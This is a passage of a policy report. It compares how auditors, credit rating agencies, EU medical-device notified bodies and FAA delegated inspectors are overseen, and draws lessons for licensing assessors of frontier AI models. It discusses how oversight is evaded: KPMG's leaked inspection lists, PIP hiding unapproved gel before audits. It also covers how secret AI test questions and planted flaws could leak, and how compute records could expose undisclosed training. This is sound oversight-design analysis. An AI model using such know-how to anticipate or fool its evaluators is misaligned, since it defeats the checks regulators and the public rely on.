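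The study's comparison group was foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors the board was not yet inspecting. To separate the effect of inspections from that of the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley, the study also looked at small American auditors, whose first inspections the board spread over three years. Investors' responses to earnings news also rose among these auditors' clients as inspections were phased in. Two of the three authors had held advisory or research posts at the board, though it did not fund the study. The study is persuasive evidence that inspections increased investors' trust in reported earnings, but it does not show that the figures became more accurate. It also does not weigh the benefits of inspections against their costs.

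The new regime drove many small firms out of the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients left. Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, date these exits to 2002–2004. The firms that left were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided peer review or broken the board's rules, and their review and inspection reports were worse. The auditors who took over their clients were more likely to issue a "going concern" opinion, a warning that a company may not survive the next year. DeFond and Lennox took this as a sign of better auditing.

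This last step is doubtful. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia compared common measures of audit quality with the board's confidential findings on individual audits. Several measures agreed with the findings, but audits that ended in a going concern opinion had more deficiencies. Some auditors may issue the warning to protect themselves instead of doing the audit work. The evidence that firms with poor records left is therefore stronger than the evidence that their successors audited better.

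Some foreign governments barred the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) from inspecting auditors in their countries. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) used this difference in access to compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Compared with auditors the board could not inspect, those it could inspect issued more going concern opinions, reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls more often, and had clients that manipulated earnings less. The two groups had not differed noticeably before the inspection regime began. The benefit appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

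Governments did not choose at random whether to let inspectors in, so other differences between countries may explain part of the result. Aobdia's warning applies to the going concern opinions but not to the other two measures. The comparison is between auditors the board could inspect, whether or not it had done so, and auditors it could not, so the result suggests that the prospect of an inspection can improve work that nobody re-checks.

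Inspections can also push auditors to report problems their clients would rather not hear about, even though an auditor that finds fault with a company's internal controls is more likely to lose the client. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox examined reports for the fiscal years 2010 to 2013. Audit firms with higher rates of inspection deficiencies in their internal control audits later issued more adverse opinions on internal controls, including to clients whose accounts did contain errors. These firms also charged higher fees, so their clients paid for at least some of the improvement.

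However, in *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found that companies did not seem to use the board's reports when choosing an auditor, although they had responded to the old peer reviews. Peer reviews gave an overall opinion on a firm's quality control, whereas the board keeps its assessment of quality control confidential. In its *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the board still warns that a report is not an "overall rating tool". Investors may find the reports more useful than clients do. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* found that clients of small auditors with deficient reports had to offer a bigger discount when they sold new shares.

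Critics have also complained that inspections mostly produce paperwork. Gipper and colleagues quote a 2009 paper that called the board's inspection model "inefficient and dysfunctional". Auditors probably did spend time on documents that improved nothing. But inspections probably did improve audits, since the studies of investors' responses, foreign auditors and internal controls all found signs of improvement using different methods. Nobody has properly compared the cost of inspections with this benefit.

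### The KPMG leak

In 2015 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had worse inspection results than its competitors. It hired a member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's inspection staff, who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board would inspect that year. A second employee also passed on internal material and moved to KPMG. A third, who stayed at the board and hoped for a job at the firm, leaked the selections for 2016 and 2017. KPMG staff then reviewed audits on the 2016 list again and improved the files after the firm had signed its opinions.

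A KPMG partner reported the scheme in February 2017, after the board's own controls had missed it for almost two years. Federal prosecutors charged six people in January 2018, and KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle with the SEC. The settlement also covered cheating by KPMG staff on internal training exams.

Inspecting a small sample of audits can discipline a whole firm because an auditor that doesn't know which files inspectors will open has to take care with all of them. If it gets the list in advance, it can tidy the chosen files and neglect the rest, and its inspection report will make the whole firm look better than it is. The board had kept firms from influencing which audits it chose, but it hadn't guarded against its own employees leaking the list to advance their careers.

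The equivalent for AI would be a list of the flaws a regulator had planted in a model to test assessors, or of the questions in a secret test. The list needs ordinary safeguards: few people should have access to it, a log should show who opened it, and the overseer should make the final choice of flaws or questions as late as possible. Staff should also have to wait before joining a firm they inspected. A waiting period deters some recruits, particularly in AI, where developers pay far more than the government does. The agency could partly offset this by paying people during the wait.

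### The board's position in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have eliminated the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. In January 2026 it cut the board's budget by 9.4% to $362 million and the chair's pay by 52%, as CFO Dive reported. The board has approved a further cut to $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Together the two cuts would reduce the budget by about an eighth from its 2025 level.

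The board's work may shrink as well. In May the SEC proposed to exempt about 80% of public companies from having an auditor attest to their internal controls, according to Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda*. DeFond and Lennox found that inspections had improved this kind of audit. The SEC has also set up its own unit that investigates audit quality and independence, among other things, according to Mondaq's *SEC Forms Beefed Up Enforcement Unit To Focus On Public Companies*.

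The board still has its legal powers. On 30 September a federal court in Washington ruled for it in a case arising from disciplinary proceedings against two anonymous auditors (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). In November the board divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units, including a Super Intelligence Unit (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). The chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants to revise the inspection programme, and in its *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* the PCAOB promises more attention to firms' quality control systems.

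The inspection reports published in August 2026 raise the question of why serious audit deficiencies fell so sharply. At the four largest firms, inspectors found such deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. George Kramer, who wrote the CLS Blue Sky Blog analysis after 12 years in the board's legal office, calculates that chance alone would produce the latest fall across the four firms about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%.

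Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, though he admits that this explanation is speculative. Firms can contest a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC for a review. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date, which might mean that some firms had objected. The chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young. Kramer wants confirmation that they took no part in decisions about the firm's report, but he doesn't accuse them of doing so.

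His calculation rules out luck, but audits may really have improved, or inspectors may have chosen different audits to review. A year earlier the board's staff had credited firms with better training and supervision, although the PCAOB added that deficiency rates were still high. The larger problem is that outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because the law keeps the drafts and the objections confidential, so an overseer could become lenient in this way without anyone outside being able to prove it. It would help if the board published how many findings its inspectors had proposed for each firm and how many it had removed, which it could do without naming clients. Mark Calabria, a new board member, has said that reports lose value when they are "too opaque", according to Accounting Today.

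### Credit ratings: registration without control of the method

The three large rating agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, also failed to warn investors about Enron. They rated its debt as investment grade, meaning relatively safe, until four days before the bankruptcy. Companies that issue bonds have generally paid for their own ratings since the 1970s. From 1975, SEC rules gave special weight to the ratings of certain agencies. The SEC's staff recognised these agencies without formal published criteria.

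Congress replaced this practice with registration in the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006. An applicant gives the SEC its methods, its conflict-of-interest policies and statistics on how its past ratings turned out. Most applicants must also supply statements from at least ten large investors who have used their ratings. In the terms that apply to AI assessors, registration is a designation rather than a licence, because an agency can publish ratings without it. However, some rules and many investors accept only ratings from registered agencies.

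| | Auditors | Rating agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Can they work without registering? | Not for public companies | Yes, but some rules and investors will ignore their ratings |
| Who chooses them? | A committee of the client's independent directors | The company issuing the debt |
| Who sets their methods? | The PCAOB, with SEC approval | Each agency |
| Who re-checks their work? | The PCAOB inspects a sample of audits | The SEC examines each agency every year |
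| What can readers see? | A report on each firm, without quality-control criticisms that the firm fixes within a year | An annual summary of the examinations, and each agency's record of defaults |

The 2006 Act came too late to affect ratings during the mortgage boom. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for Congress, found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Banks could take a package of mortgages to whichever agency would give it the top rating, and a few banks accounted for a large share of this business.

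The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to set up an office for rating agencies and examine each registered agency every year. Examiners check whether the agency follows its own methods, manages its conflicts of interest and has working internal controls. They do not decide whether a rating was right, because Congress kept the ban on regulating the substance of ratings. The SEC publishes a summary of the examinations but has generally not named the agency concerned in each finding. Investors therefore learn less about a particular agency from the summary than they learn about an audit firm from a PCAOB report.

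The mandatory disclosures are more useful. Each agency must publish its rating history and how often borrowers in each rating category defaulted over one, three and ten years. Each new rating comes with a form that explains its main assumptions and limits. Anyone can then compare an agency's past ratings with what happened later, without relying on the SEC's judgement.

The SEC can also suspend an agency for one type of security. In 2015 S&P agreed to stop rating certain commercial mortgage securities for a year and to pay $77 million to settle charges over its methods. A limited suspension is a credible threat even when the agency is too important to close. The FRONTIER Act could allow similar suspensions, so that an IVO with poor biological tests would lose only its permission to judge biological risks.

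### Competition and legal risk

Fitch's growth made it possible to test whether competition improves assessors. Mergers and new business had raised its market share from around a tenth in the late 1990s to about a third a decade later. Fitch had grown faster in some industries than in others, and Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn used this difference in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) to study how competition affected the ratings that S&P and Moody's issued.

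Where Fitch gained market share, its older rivals' ratings moved closer to AAA. Those ratings also corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded and became worse at predicting which companies would default. This decline in accuracy matters because higher ratings alone might only mean that companies had become safer. The average change in ratings was modest, at most about half a step on the scale for a typical difference in Fitch's share, but it was in the direction one would expect if agencies were competing for clients by rating them generously.

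In a 2015 re-examination, Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang disputed the claim that competition from Fitch inflated credit ratings. They argued that Fitch had grown in industries whose ratings were high for other reasons, and after controlling for this they found no link between its market share and inflated ratings. Their finding weakens the case against competition among rating agencies.

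The effect of a new competitor seems to depend on who pays it. Han Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk and became more informative to investors after Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, began rating the same companies. An agency paid by investors has no issuer to please, and readers can compare its ratings with those that issuers pay for. A group of insurers or large AI customers could pay for rival assessments of frontier models in the same way, if developers gave their assessor enough access. Egan-Jones could work largely from public accounts, but an AI assessor usually cannot learn enough without access to the developer.

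Legal threats can also make ratings worse. Dodd-Frank made it easier to sue and penalise agencies. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), and found that ratings became lower but no more accurate. Agencies gave more false warnings, meaning poor ratings for companies that did not default within a year, and investors learned less from a downgrade. The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch had a small market share and S&P and Moody's had the most reputation to protect.

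An agency that faces blame only for ratings that prove too high will rate everyone lower. The study tested whether the business cycle explained its results and concluded that it did not. But a comparison of the years around a financial crisis cannot fully rule that out, and the law covered every American agency at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. The study still supports some caution about Ohio's rule that an IVO loses its licence after a harm, because an assessor could protect itself by condemning every model, and developers would soon ignore its assessments.

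Dodd-Frank removed an exemption that had protected rating agencies from liability as experts when a bond's offering documents quoted their ratings, and the change failed within days. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, but SEC rules required ratings in the documents for some securities backed by loans, so new public sales of those securities stopped in July 2010. The SEC's staff promised not to enforce the requirement, at first for six months and then indefinitely. A law that requires companies to obtain an assessment also has to keep liability low enough that someone will provide one.

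### The plan to assign raters

Senator Al Franken proposed a more direct remedy for the client-pays model. Under his 2010 amendment, an SEC-supervised board would choose the agency for the first rating of a complex security, such as a package of mortgages, instead of the company selling it. Investors would hold a majority on the board. It could use a lottery or rotation, or give more work to agencies with better records, but it could not consider the issuer's preference. The issuer would still pay for the rating and could buy further ratings from any agency.

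The Senate adopted the amendment 64 to 35. In negotiations with the House, Congress replaced it with a requirement that the SEC study the problem and then set up Franken's system, or a better one, if the SEC judged this necessary or appropriate. In a December 2012 report, SEC staff recommended neither and proposed a public discussion. The SEC held the discussion in May 2013 but has never written a rule to set up either system.

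Opponents reasonably objected that investors might take an assigned rating for a government endorsement, that an agency with guaranteed work might stop improving, and that agencies on the board could steer business to themselves. Franken's design partly addressed these concerns by letting the board reward accuracy. But the agencies and issuers both benefited from the old arrangement, and the amendment's fate depended on the SEC, which could decide it was unnecessary. If Congress wants assigned assessors for AI, it should put the assignment in the statute itself. The proposal was never tried in the ratings market, so the evidence on random assignment comes mainly from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

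### What AI oversight could borrow

The PCAOB's funding model would work well for an AI overseer. If the 2026 fee of $306 million fell equally on the roughly 4,700 exchange-listed companies that A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) mentions, each would pay about $65,000, and losing any one of them would barely affect the budget. An AI overseer with $30 million a year would need $5 million from each of six large developers. They can afford it, but payment has to be a legal duty, because a developer that supplied a sixth of the money and was free to withdraw it would have a good deal of influence over the overseer.

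The Sarbanes-Oxley rules on consulting, rotation and later employment could also apply to AI assessors. The rule that a committee of independent directors hires the auditor is harder to copy. Those directors act for shareholders, who lose money when the accounts are false. The people a dangerous model might harm are mostly not shareholders, so an AI developer's directors may want an easy assessment as much as its managers do, and it would be better for a public body to hire the assessor.

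Accounting standards do not transfer to AI. When the PCAOB opened, it could adopt the profession's existing auditing standards while it wrote its own, but an AI overseer would have none to adopt. The July 2026 version of a California bill gave an accountant a seat on a proposed commission on standards for AI auditors, which makes sense for the parts of an audit that deal with evidence and independence, but accountants can't say how many attempts are enough to show that a model will not help with a weapon.

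Deficiency rates tell an inspector less when an assessor has few clients. The PCAOB examined 64 audits at each of the four largest firms, enough to calculate a deficiency rate and notice a suspicious fall. An AI assessor might have two clients, so its rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. But with perhaps a dozen audits a year in the whole field, an overseer could re-check every one, and no assessor could expect a poor audit to escape inspection. The overseer would need more expertise per audit than the PCAOB has, but far fewer people.

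Regulators would find it about as hard to revoke an AI assessor's licence as to close one of the largest audit firms. Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market's value, and after Arthur Andersen collapsed, government officials were reluctant to lose another. Fines and limited suspensions would be more credible threats.

Good record-keeping would be the easiest part of financial auditing to copy. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Sarbanes-Oxley requires auditors to keep their audit papers for seven years, and KPMG's revised files show why the date of each entry matters. Illinois lets developers restrict an auditor's note-taking. It could require the auditor to write full notes,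 date each entry, and leave them in a locked archive at the developer's office, where a regulator could read them.

Credit ratings can be checked against default statistics, and AI assessors' predictions could be checked in a similar way. Catastrophes are too rare to score assessors by, but they could make smaller predictions, such as how long a safeguard would withstand skilled attackers or which tasks a model would be able to do with better tools. A public body could later publish how often each assessor had been right. The scores would have to count false alarms as well as missed dangers.

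## Medical devices in Europe: stricter admission of private assessors

A breast implant needs a certificate from a notified body before anyone can sell it in the European Union. Notified bodies are state-authorised assessors, and the AI Act uses the same kind of assessor for some high-risk products. The directive that governed most medical devices until 2021 let a manufacturer apply to any suitable body, including one in another country. The manufacturer paid for the assessment, and the certificate allowed it to sell the device throughout the EU.

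Until 2013, the authority in an assessor's home country decided alone whether to admit it, and supervised it afterwards. The directive required assessors to be independent, carry liability insurance and have enough scientific staff, but each authority judged for itself what was enough. When an authority was lax, most of the patients it put at risk lived in other countries. In 2012, about 80 assessors competed for manufacturers' business.

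### The implants and the missing gel

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, chose the German certification company TÜV Rheinland as its assessor. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, gives the fullest official chronology. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. When the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also had to examine their design. PIP submitted the design on 25 February 2004 and received its certificate 19 days later.

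The design specified a silicone gel from an American supplier, Nusil. By then PIP had been filling many implants with unapproved industrial silicone for over a year. Its purchases of Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002 and reached zero in 2004, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that year. PIP deleted its purchases of the industrial silicone from the purchasing database but left the Nusil records intact. Anyone who compared those records with the production figures would have seen that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004 while still making the implants.

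TÜV's auditors were at PIP for three days in November 2004. According to the French judgment, they checked the purchasing department then and at later audits up to February 2009, but did not make this comparison. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), which relies on facts from the German courts, states instead that TÜV never inspected business records and made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. Either way, the visits were unlikely to find the unapproved gel, because PIP's employees hid it whenever they heard that an audit was coming.

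An unusually high rate of early ruptures finally prompted an investigation, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions*. The French medical safety agency inspected PIP in March 2010 and found the wrong gel within two days. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and its founder was sentenced to four years in prison. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP : la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès* reports that about 30,000 French women were affected and more than 18,000 of them had their implants removed. Tens of thousands of women in other countries also had PIP implants.

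TÜV argued in court that PIP had deceived it and that nothing had pointed to a problem with the gel. It said that auditors comparing purchases with production would have had to pick one gel out of a long list of raw materials and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. This defence is hard to accept for a year in which PIP bought none of the gel, though it would be fair if purchases had been only a little low.

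An AI assessor could run a similar check by comparing the computing power a developer has used with the training runs it has declared. A large amount of computing power that those runs do not explain might mean that the developer had trained a model it did not disclose. To hide this, the developer would have to falsify both sets of records, and people who falsify one set often forget the other, as PIP did.

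### Whether the assessor owed patients anything

PIP could not pay its victims. *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux* notes that PIP's insurance was capped at €3 million, or about €460 per victim. Thousands of women therefore sued TÜV. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, every German court that had ruled by then had rejected such claims.

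Elisabeth Schmitt, one of the German claimants, received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed in 2012 and sought €40,000. The lower courts ruled that TÜV's contract was with PIP and that TÜV's work was not meant to protect patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who receive the device. A body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But it had to be alert, and once it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take every step needed to find out whether the certificate should stand. The court left national law to determine when a careless body must compensate patients.

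French courts then considered what evidence TÜV had. In February 2021, an appeal court held TÜV liable for the first time. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) reasoned that the gap between gel and implants called for surprise visits, which would have exposed the fraud. It awarded €3,000 to each successful claimant and rejected about 6,200 others for lack of evidence. DW's *PIP breast implants* puts the number of successful claimants at more than 13,000.

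In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but sent most of the rest of the case to another appeal court. The Aix judges had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have exposed it. In a separate ruling the same day, *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation rejected a lower court's view that TÜV did not need to make surprise visits before September 2006.

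Courts have since begun ordering final payments instead of advances. In January 2026 the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay between €6,000 and €47,000 each to 371 women, most of them British, according to the news agency EFE. Their lawyer expects a series of similar decisions over the next two years.

So L, the assessor's loss if caught, was large for TÜV as a company. But the awards came almost 16 years after the fraud was discovered, and an auditor deciding in 2004 whether to spend another afternoon on the purchasing records would hardly have considered damages awarded in 2026. Lawsuits can compensate victims, but they are too slow to be an assessor's main reason for working carefully.

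The duty to be alert would still be a sensible standard for AI assessors, because it punishes them for ignoring evidence in front of them but not for missing a well-hidden problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed assessor would probably be immune even if it ignored such evidence, unless its misconduct was wilful.

### The response from 2013

National authorities began to inspect notified bodies together with experts from other countries and the Commission. Maxwell, in *Much ground already covered by joint assessments of EU notified bodies*, dates the first voluntary joint assessments to January 2013. FDAnews' *Joint Audits of Notified Bodies Show EU Is ‘Raising the Bar’* reports that inspectors found room for improvement in the planning, scope and depth of the bodies' surveillance of manufacturers, the same failings that had let PIP continue. A Commission regulation soon made joint assessments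 compulsory. By April 2014 there had been five compulsory assessments, one of which led to a negative decision, according to FDAnews' *Report Shows Strides in Implementing EU Joint Action Plan on Devices*. That is a high rate for organisations that were already supposed to meet the standard, though five cases are too few to generalise from.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, went much further by requiring every notified body to submit a new application, including those that had been certifying devices for 20 years. MedDeviceGuide's *Notified bodies* reproduces the steps. The national authority reviews the application and sends a preliminary report to the Commission. Within 14 days, the Commission and a group of national experts appoint a joint team, normally of three people, to assess the applicant. The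 national authority still makes the final decision, but it can no longer assess a weak applicant without outside review.

The MDR also changed the work itself:

- Notified bodies must make unannounced visits to factories, and must check samples of devices against the approved design.
- The people who review products need several years of relevant professional experience, and each body needs clinical experts of its own.
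- For certain high-risk devices, including the riskiest implants, a panel of independent experts can examine the notified body's judgement of the clinical evidence before it issues a certificate. The body may disagree with the panel but has to explain why.

Unannounced visits directly address what happened at PIP. The expert panel is the most interesting idea for AI because it reviews an assessor's reasoning before the product goes on sale, when a mistake is still easy to correct. It also needs less access than a repeated test, because it works from the assessor's report.

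National authorities continue to monitor the bodies every year after admission. The European Commission's *Monitoring notified bodies new MDR and IVDR reports* (2026) provides public summaries of the authorities' monitoring in 2025.

### The queue

The EU adopted the MDR in April 2017 and originally planned to apply it from May 2020. At the end of 2020 it had only 18 notified bodies. The table takes the number of bodies from *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) and *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), both by Team-NB, the bodies' trade association. The running totals come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission paid for.

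| Year | Notified bodies | Applications so far, by October | Certificates so far, by October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 3,920 (September) | 502 (September) |
| 2022 | 36 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| 2023 | 42 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| 2024 | 50 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| 2025 | 52 | 33,107 | 17,507 |

*Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, 2022) reported in November 2022 that more than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules would expire by the end of 2024. Over the previous 13 months, the notified bodies had issued about 1,500 certificates under the new rules. At that pace, they would have needed about 12 years to issue 17,000. This comparison is rough because old certificates are not always replaced one for one, but no reasonable correction would have reduced the estimate to the two years that remained.

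If the EU had kept to its deadline, hospitals would have lost devices they had used safely for years, so it extended the deadline. It had already postponed the MDR by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. In 2023 it extended the validity of old certificates to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and 2028 for most others, provided that manufacturers had applied for new ones in time. It also dropped the date by which sellers had to clear their old stock, according to a European Commission (2023) factsheet. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes the repeated extensions to the shortage of capacity at notified bodies.

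Manufacturers still wait a long time for each certificate. In the Austrian institute's survey of February 2026, 62% of the bodies that had issued certificates for a manufacturer's quality system usually took 13 to 18 months from the signing of the contract. For a quality system and a product together, 51% took 13 to 18 months and another 41% took longer. PIP's 19 days were plainly too few, but an assessment that takes 18 months isn't necessarily many times better.

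Manufacturers account for much of the delay. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* attributes 58% of the time to the manufacturer and 42% to the notified body. In the Austrian survey, only 14 of 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the files they received were complete. The bodies had refused 3% of applications, most often because the device was outside their authorised field or the paperwork was incomplete, and seldom because they lacked staff. Manufacturers had to learn the new rules at the same time as their assessors.

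Capacity did grow, and the bodies issued about 7,000 certificates in the year to October 2025, roughly five times their pace in 2022. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that they have since cut staff because they have less work. The lawmakers' mistake was to set one expiry date for the old certificates without knowing how long it would take to admit the new assessors, hire their experts and prepare manufacturers.

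### Whether patients are safer

There is little evidence that the stricter rules have prevented injuries, and their costs are much easier to demonstrate than their benefits. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules*, the Commission's evaluation of 2024 and 2025 found that the rules had strengthened safety and performance, but that the costs to manufacturers were high and often disproportionate.

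The effect of the new rules on patients is hard to measure. Extensions left many devices on sale with their old certificates, so patients have not had the full benefit of the new system. The rules also took effect throughout the EU at once, leaving no similar group of countries without them. Incident reports are a poor substitute for a comparison because better reporting can make safe devices look worse. France made its register of breast implants compulsory in 2024, and *Bilan de matériovigilance sur les prothèses mammaires* (2026), a review by the French medicines agency ANSM, examines the effect of that change alongside incidents from 2021 to 2024.

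The most convincing test would compare failure rates for similar devices certified under the old and new rules. A 2012 British report made a similar comparison when it found that PIP's implants ruptured twice as often as others. Device registers may eventually make it possible to compare the old and new rules. For now, the case for strict admission rests mainly on the weaknesses that joint assessments found in the bodies, and on the reasonable assumption that better assessors catch more bad devices.

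### The Commission's retreat

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the MDR. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) explains that certificates would no longer expire after five years. Notified bodies would instead carry out periodic, risk-based reviews, and manufacturers would have more flexibility in the clinical evidence they use. Some reusable surgical instruments, software and implant accessories would move into lower risk classes. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that a device in a low enough class would no longer need a notified body.

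The proposal would reduce the assessors' workload but keep the checks on who may do the work. The European Parliament's summary lists stronger oversight of notified bodies among the reasons for extra spending. But the Commission had already relaxed that oversight in one respect, by moving the first complete re-assessment of a body from three years after admission to five. Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time* describes this change as a way to free up capacity.

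Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal. Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) expected adoption by summer 2026, which would be very quick for a 170-page text. In March the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed it as a proposal before Parliament.

A shortage of assessors helps protect their independence. When manufacturers are queuing, a notified body that loses a client can replace it at once, so F, the value of keeping that client, is close to zero and the body gains little from being lenient. If the reform removes work while more than 50 bodies have staff to keep busy, they will have to compete for clients again. The Commission has good reasons to cut the burden, but it should expect more pressure on the bodies' independence and inspect them more often.

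### Where only a few organisations can do the work

Frontier AI would have the disadvantages of scarce assessors without this advantage, because an assessor that lost one of its few possible clients would have no others waiting to replace it.

Strict admission could also quickly cause a shortage. If six developers each needed an embedded team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, the field would need 36 qualified people. If a strict licensing authority approved organisations with only 24 such people between them, two developers would have no assessor. The authority would then have to delay their models, let the developers release them without an assessment, or license people it had just judged inadequate.

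Europe could extend its deadlines at a tolerable risk because most of the devices concerned had been in use for years, and doctors knew how they behaved. A new AI model has no such record, so an extension would cover the systems about which least is known. Holding models back until they are assessed is not realistic either, since a model would often be replaced before an 18-month assessment was finished. In 2026 alone, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5.

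The FRONTIER Act would avoid the European deadlock by making assessments compulsory only after the first assessor is licensed, but that could delay them indefinitely. Illinois avoids the deadlock by having no admission test for assessors. It would be better to open admission at least two years before assessments become compulsory, and to publish how many developers the approved assessors can serve.

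Licensing assessors for specific risks would also help. A European notified body may certify only the types of device it has shown it understands. Similarly, an AI authority could license SecureBio to assess biological risks but not a developer's cybersecurity. Specialists could then start work without waiting for an assessor competent in every area. A public body such as CAISI could assess developers when no other assessor had capacity, provided it had the money to keep enough staff for the busiest months.

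## Aviation: delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Whereas European makers of medical devices pay a separate company to check their riskier products, American aircraft makers do much of the checking with their own staff. These employees act on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing had more than 1,000 of them in early 2024. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, then a new model, killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. The inquiries that followed documented in detail how assessors inside a company behave under pressure.

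### Employees who act for the regulator

Congress has allowed aviation regulators to delegate certification work since the 1920s. Under the current statute, summarised in the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, the agency may let a qualified private person do the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which covers a whole organisation. According to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the new programme expanded the tasks that could be delegated and made more organisations eligible to apply. Boeing received its first ODAs in 2009.

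The federal rules in eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) require a company applying for delegation to show it has enough experienced staff and to submit a manual for the FAA's approval. The company then sets up a unit that may perform only the functions listed in the manual. It must give the unit's members enough authority and protect them from interference and conflicting duties. The FAA can inspect the company's facilities and records at any time and can suspend or end the delegation for any reason.

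The law firm Adams and Reese explains that the FAA reviews the unit's work on a new design and issues the type certificate, which approves the design, only if it agrees. A unit may, however, issue the airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft, which confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

This arrangement makes the assessor more dependent on the company than an outside firm would be. An audit firm can replace a lost client, but a unit member's only client is also the employer who decides on pay and promotion. In the inequality F > p × L, F is the unit member's career. AI evaluators embedded in a developer, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, are better protected because another organisation pays them. But they too depend on the company for access, work beside the people they are checking and may want a job there later. They also learn things that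 no public official knows, so what they are required to report matters a great deal.

### How MCAS reached the aircraft

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle at which it meets the air.

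The fullest account of the software's approval is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's chronology is harder to dismiss than its conclusions about Boeing's culture because it comes largely from the company's own emails and minutes.

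In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing had no duty to report the test. Four unit members knew of it, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

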